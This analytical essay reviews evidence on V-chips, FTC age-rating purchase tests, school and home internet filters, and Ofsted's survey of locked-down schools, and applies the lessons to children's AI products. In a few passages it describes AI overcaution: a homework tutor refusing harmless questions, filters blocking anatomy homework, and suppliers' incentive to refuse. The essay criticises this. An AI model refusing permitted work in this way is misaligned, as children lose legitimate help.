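Far fewer parents used the V-chip than had said they would. In a 1999 poll, 77% said they would use one if they had it, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Off*. The Kaiser Family Foundation (2001) surveyed parents a year and a half after the V-chip requirement took effect and found that 17% of those who owned one, or 7% of all parents, were using it to block programmes. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that 53% of the owners didn't know their television had a V-chip, and that nearly two-thirds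 of those who did know had not used it. Victoria Rideout of the foundation explained that nobody stood to make money by promoting it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2003) ran a year-long experiment with 110 families to test whether better information would lead more of them to use the V-chip. Of the families given detailed instructions and an explanation of the ratings, 36% tried it, compared with 23% of those given less information. In the comparison group, none of the families that bought a television with a V-chip during the year tried it. These figures include families who tried the chip even once, so fewer will have kept it on. The chip was hard to find and to program, and only 4% of the parents knew that a D in a rating meant suggestive dialogue.

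More than half of all parents used the ratings to choose programmes, although two in five thought the ratings inaccurate. Parents can read a label in a few seconds, but they have to find, understand and set a control buried in a menu. AI products have the same weakness if parents must link an account before they receive any alerts. A supplier that wants most children protected should switch the protection on from the start.

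### Checking ages at the till

American video games carry age ratings from an industry body, and shops decide whether to enforce them. California tried to make enforcement compulsory for violent games, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown*. The FTC tested whether shops enforced the ratings by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy games rated M, which are meant for people aged 17 and over.

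| Year of test | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005–06 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The 2005–06 test covered 406 shops in 43 states. The FTC found that national chains sold to 35% of the children and smaller sellers to 63%. Staff asked the buyer's age in 50% of visits, up from 15% in 2000. Sales to children had halved again by 2008, which the FTC called a major improvement.

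Access control can therefore improve a great deal, even without a law requiring it. It isn't certain that the tests caused the change, since politicians and parents were also putting pressure on shops. But the agency repeated the same simple test for 12 years, and by the end it was publishing results for individual chains, which gave each one a reason to do better than its rivals.

A shop's good result for one product was a poor guide to its result for another. In 2012 Target refused to sell an M-rated game on all 37 visits, yet sold R-rated DVDs, also meant for those aged 17 and over, to 51% of the children. Across all shops, 30% of the children could buy an R-rated DVD and 47% a CD with a warning about explicit content, according to the FTC. An AI company that blocks pornography reliably may do badly on eating disorders, so a tester has to report each subject separately. The shop tests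 also didn't count children who got the game from a parent or an older brother.

### Filters in American schools and libraries

In 2000 Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which requires schools and libraries to use filters only if they take certain federal money for internet access. The filters must block obscene images and images of child sexual abuse and, when a minor is using the computer, images that are harmful to minors.

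The Supreme Court upheld the library rules by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four of the justices, accepted that filters block some harmless pages. He thought this did not make the law unconstitutional because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or switch the filter off. Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but left room for a new challenge if a library couldn't do that promptly. A child using an AI homework tutor at home has no librarian to ask when the tutor refuses a harmless question.

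In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) imitated teenagers' searches and ran the results through seven filtering products on three settings to measure what the filters blocked.

| Setting | Pornographic pages blocked | Health pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
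| Strictest | 91% | 24% |

Compared with the least strict setting, the strictest blocked four more of every hundred pornographic pages and about 23 more of every hundred health pages. Most of the wrongly blocked health pages were therefore due to the choice of setting, and a library could comply with the Act without blocking them. However, even the least strict setting blocked about a tenth of the health pages found by searching for some terms, such as "condoms" and "gay". Modern AI filters make similar mistakes with anatomy homework. The percentages no longer apply, because the software of 2002 was far cruder than a current guard model, but stricter filtering still blocks more harmless material along with the harmful.

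### Home filters and what teenagers still saw

Britain went further than most of Europe by putting filters on household internet connections. From 2013 the four largest broadband providers, under pressure from the government, asked new customers whether they wanted one. Ofcom reported in 2014 that 4% to 8% of new customers at three of the providers had taken up the filter, as had 36% at the fourth, TalkTalk. Many of those customers had no children. Providers later switched filters on by default for new subscribers.

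The best evidence on whether such filters protect anyone comes from *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018), which reports two studies. The first used interviews from 2010 with 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, almost all in the EU. Parents said whether they used a filter. Children wrote down whether they had seen any of four kinds of sexual material online in the past year, and sealed their answers in an envelope.

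Of the children without a filter, 23.2% had seen some, compared with 16.5% of those with one. To judge whether that gap mattered, Przybylski and Nash borrowed a measure from medicine, where researchers count how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit. The number of households that must filter for one more child to avoid the material is

1 / (risk without a filter − risk with a filter) = 1 / (0.232 − 0.165) ≈ 15

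They had decided that a useful filter should need fewer than ten. For specific kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent pornography.

Even the figure of 15 may make filters look more effective than they are. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds see far less sexual material regardless of filters. If the six age groups were the same size and filters had no effect, children with filters would still report about three percentage points less exposure, nearly half of the gap, just because they were younger.

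For the second study, the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting any data. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents, nearly half of whom used filters from their broadband or mobile provider. This time the filters made no difference to whether teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months. About 39% had, both with and without filters. Teenagers with filters were more likely to have seen violent pornography, at nearly 14% compared with 7% of those without.

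Filters probably don't lead teenagers to violent pornography. Some parents probably turned the filter on after they found out what their child was watching, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. The study also relied on self-reports, so some parents may have been wrong about their own filter. But an earlier study by the same researchers, based on 1,030 interviews in British homes, also found that household filters did not reduce upsetting experiences online, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Przybylski and Nash want trials that assign filters to families at random, which would provide much stronger evidence than another survey.

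Wrongful blocking is no better measured. In 2014 the Open Rights Group, a British campaign for digital rights, found that at least one broadband or mobile filter blocked about a fifth of the 100,000 most visited websites. That count includes pornography that the filters were meant to block, so it is not an error rate. The BBFC also rules on disputed sites for mobile networks, which set their filters to its standard for 18-rated material. In 2022 it considered 36 sites and released 15 from the filters. People ask for a ruling only when they suspect a mistake, so this doesn't give an error rate either. But it does show that appealing to an outside body can correct a filter, and few children's AI products offer such an appeal.

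These results can be consistent with the American test, in which filters caught around nine pornographic pages in ten. That test counted the pages a filter stopped, while these studies measured what teenagers had seen anywhere, including on a friend's phone or in a group chat. A filter can block most pornographic pages and still have hardly any effect on what teenagers see.

### Locked-down and managed schools

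Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, visited 35 schools between April and July 2009 for its report *The safe use of new technologies* (2010). Thirteen had "locked down" systems, which blocked almost every website until an adult approved it. Others had "managed" systems, which blocked fewer sites and relied more on teaching pupils to judge risks.

Ofsted found that a locked-down system kept pupils safe while they were in school, but those pupils knew less about staying safe online. The inspectors judged them more vulnerable overall because they used the open internet elsewhere without practice. All five schools that Ofsted rated outstanding for online safety had managed systems rather than locked-down ones. Locked-down systems also wasted time, as older pupils described long searches that ended at blocked pages and then having to find a teacher or technician to unlock them.

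This survey was small and left out schools that Ofsted had previously judged inadequate, and the inspectors used their judgement rather than counting harm. The outstanding schools also had well-planned lessons on online safety and staff who shared responsibility for it, so the teaching may deserve more credit than the filter settings. The survey is good evidence that a strict filter doesn't replace teaching, but weak evidence that loosening a filter makes children safer.

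Becta (2008), then the government's agency for technology in schools, pointed to press attention and the fear that parents would sue as reasons why so many schools filtered the internet so strictly. These pressures gave schools a strong incentive to avoid the worst case. An AI supplier has the same incentive, because a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, while refusing a question almost never does.

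A tutor trained only on text written for children would be the AI equivalent of a locked-down system. It might be very safe but still leave a child unprepared for the general chatbot on a parent's phone. England's current AI standards for schools lean towards the managed approach in one respect, since they call for filtering that adjusts to a pupil's age. In three primary schools visited in 2009, pupils who came across something unpleasant could cover the screen with a cartoon character and then tell an adult. This would be easy to copy in an AI tutor, and the button would also catch some of what the filter missed.

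### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A film is finished before anyone rates it. The BBFC classified 1,315 cinema films in 2025, which would take about 2,600 hours to watch at two hours each. If a children's product answered a million messages a day, reviewing one day's answers at a minute each would take nearly 16,700 hours, more than six times as long. Nobody can rate all those answers before children read them, and the same question may get a different answer the next day.

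A single examination before release, which is enough for a film, is therefore not enough for a chatbot. A regulator could still give a product an age rating, but the rating would cover only one version of the model, the filter and the settings. It could also state only the probability that the chatbot would produce a sex scene, whereas a film without one will never show one, however often a child watches it.

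Cutting a scene from a film is a poor analogy for removing a subject from a model's weights. The cut scene is certainly gone, and the rest of the film is unchanged. Removing a subject from the weights may leave some of it behind, and may also change how the model handles other subjects.

The BBFC's newer methods are closer to what AI would need. Netflix and Prime Video now rate their own programmes to the board's standards, and the board checks the ratings. For HBO Max's UK launch, the BBFC built an AI tool that marked violence, nudity and bad language for its staff to review. The staff made every final decision and classified the whole catalogue in six months, which would otherwise have taken about 1,570 working days. Staff couldn't review an AI product's answers this way, because a child needs a reply within moments. An outside body could still audit a supplier's filter as the BBFC audits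 Netflix, by checking a sample of its decisions.

The lessons about people apply best to AI products, because parents and companies have changed less than the technology. Most parents will keep the default settings. Undercover tests are also easy to adapt, since a tester can open an account as a ten-year-old, ask the important questions and publish the failures under the product's name. However, a chatbot needs far more tests than the few dozen visits from which the FTC could learn something about a chain.

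The disappointing results for home filters apply only in part to AI products. Przybylski and Nash's findings are a reason to doubt any supplier who promises that its filter, or its carefully cleaned model, will reduce the harmful material a child sees overall, since the child will use other products too. But they don't show that an AI filter will let harmful answers through, because a home filter covers one of many routes to pornography, while every answer from a homework tutor passes through the tutor's own filter.

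The older systems offer the least guidance on romance and dependence. Films can't use a child's name or prompt her to stay longer, so film examiners have never had to judge several weeks of conversation with one lonely viewer. The television watershed is the closest precedent, because it limits when children can watch without requiring anyone to judge each sentence. California's two-hour daily limit on companion chatbots works in a similar way.
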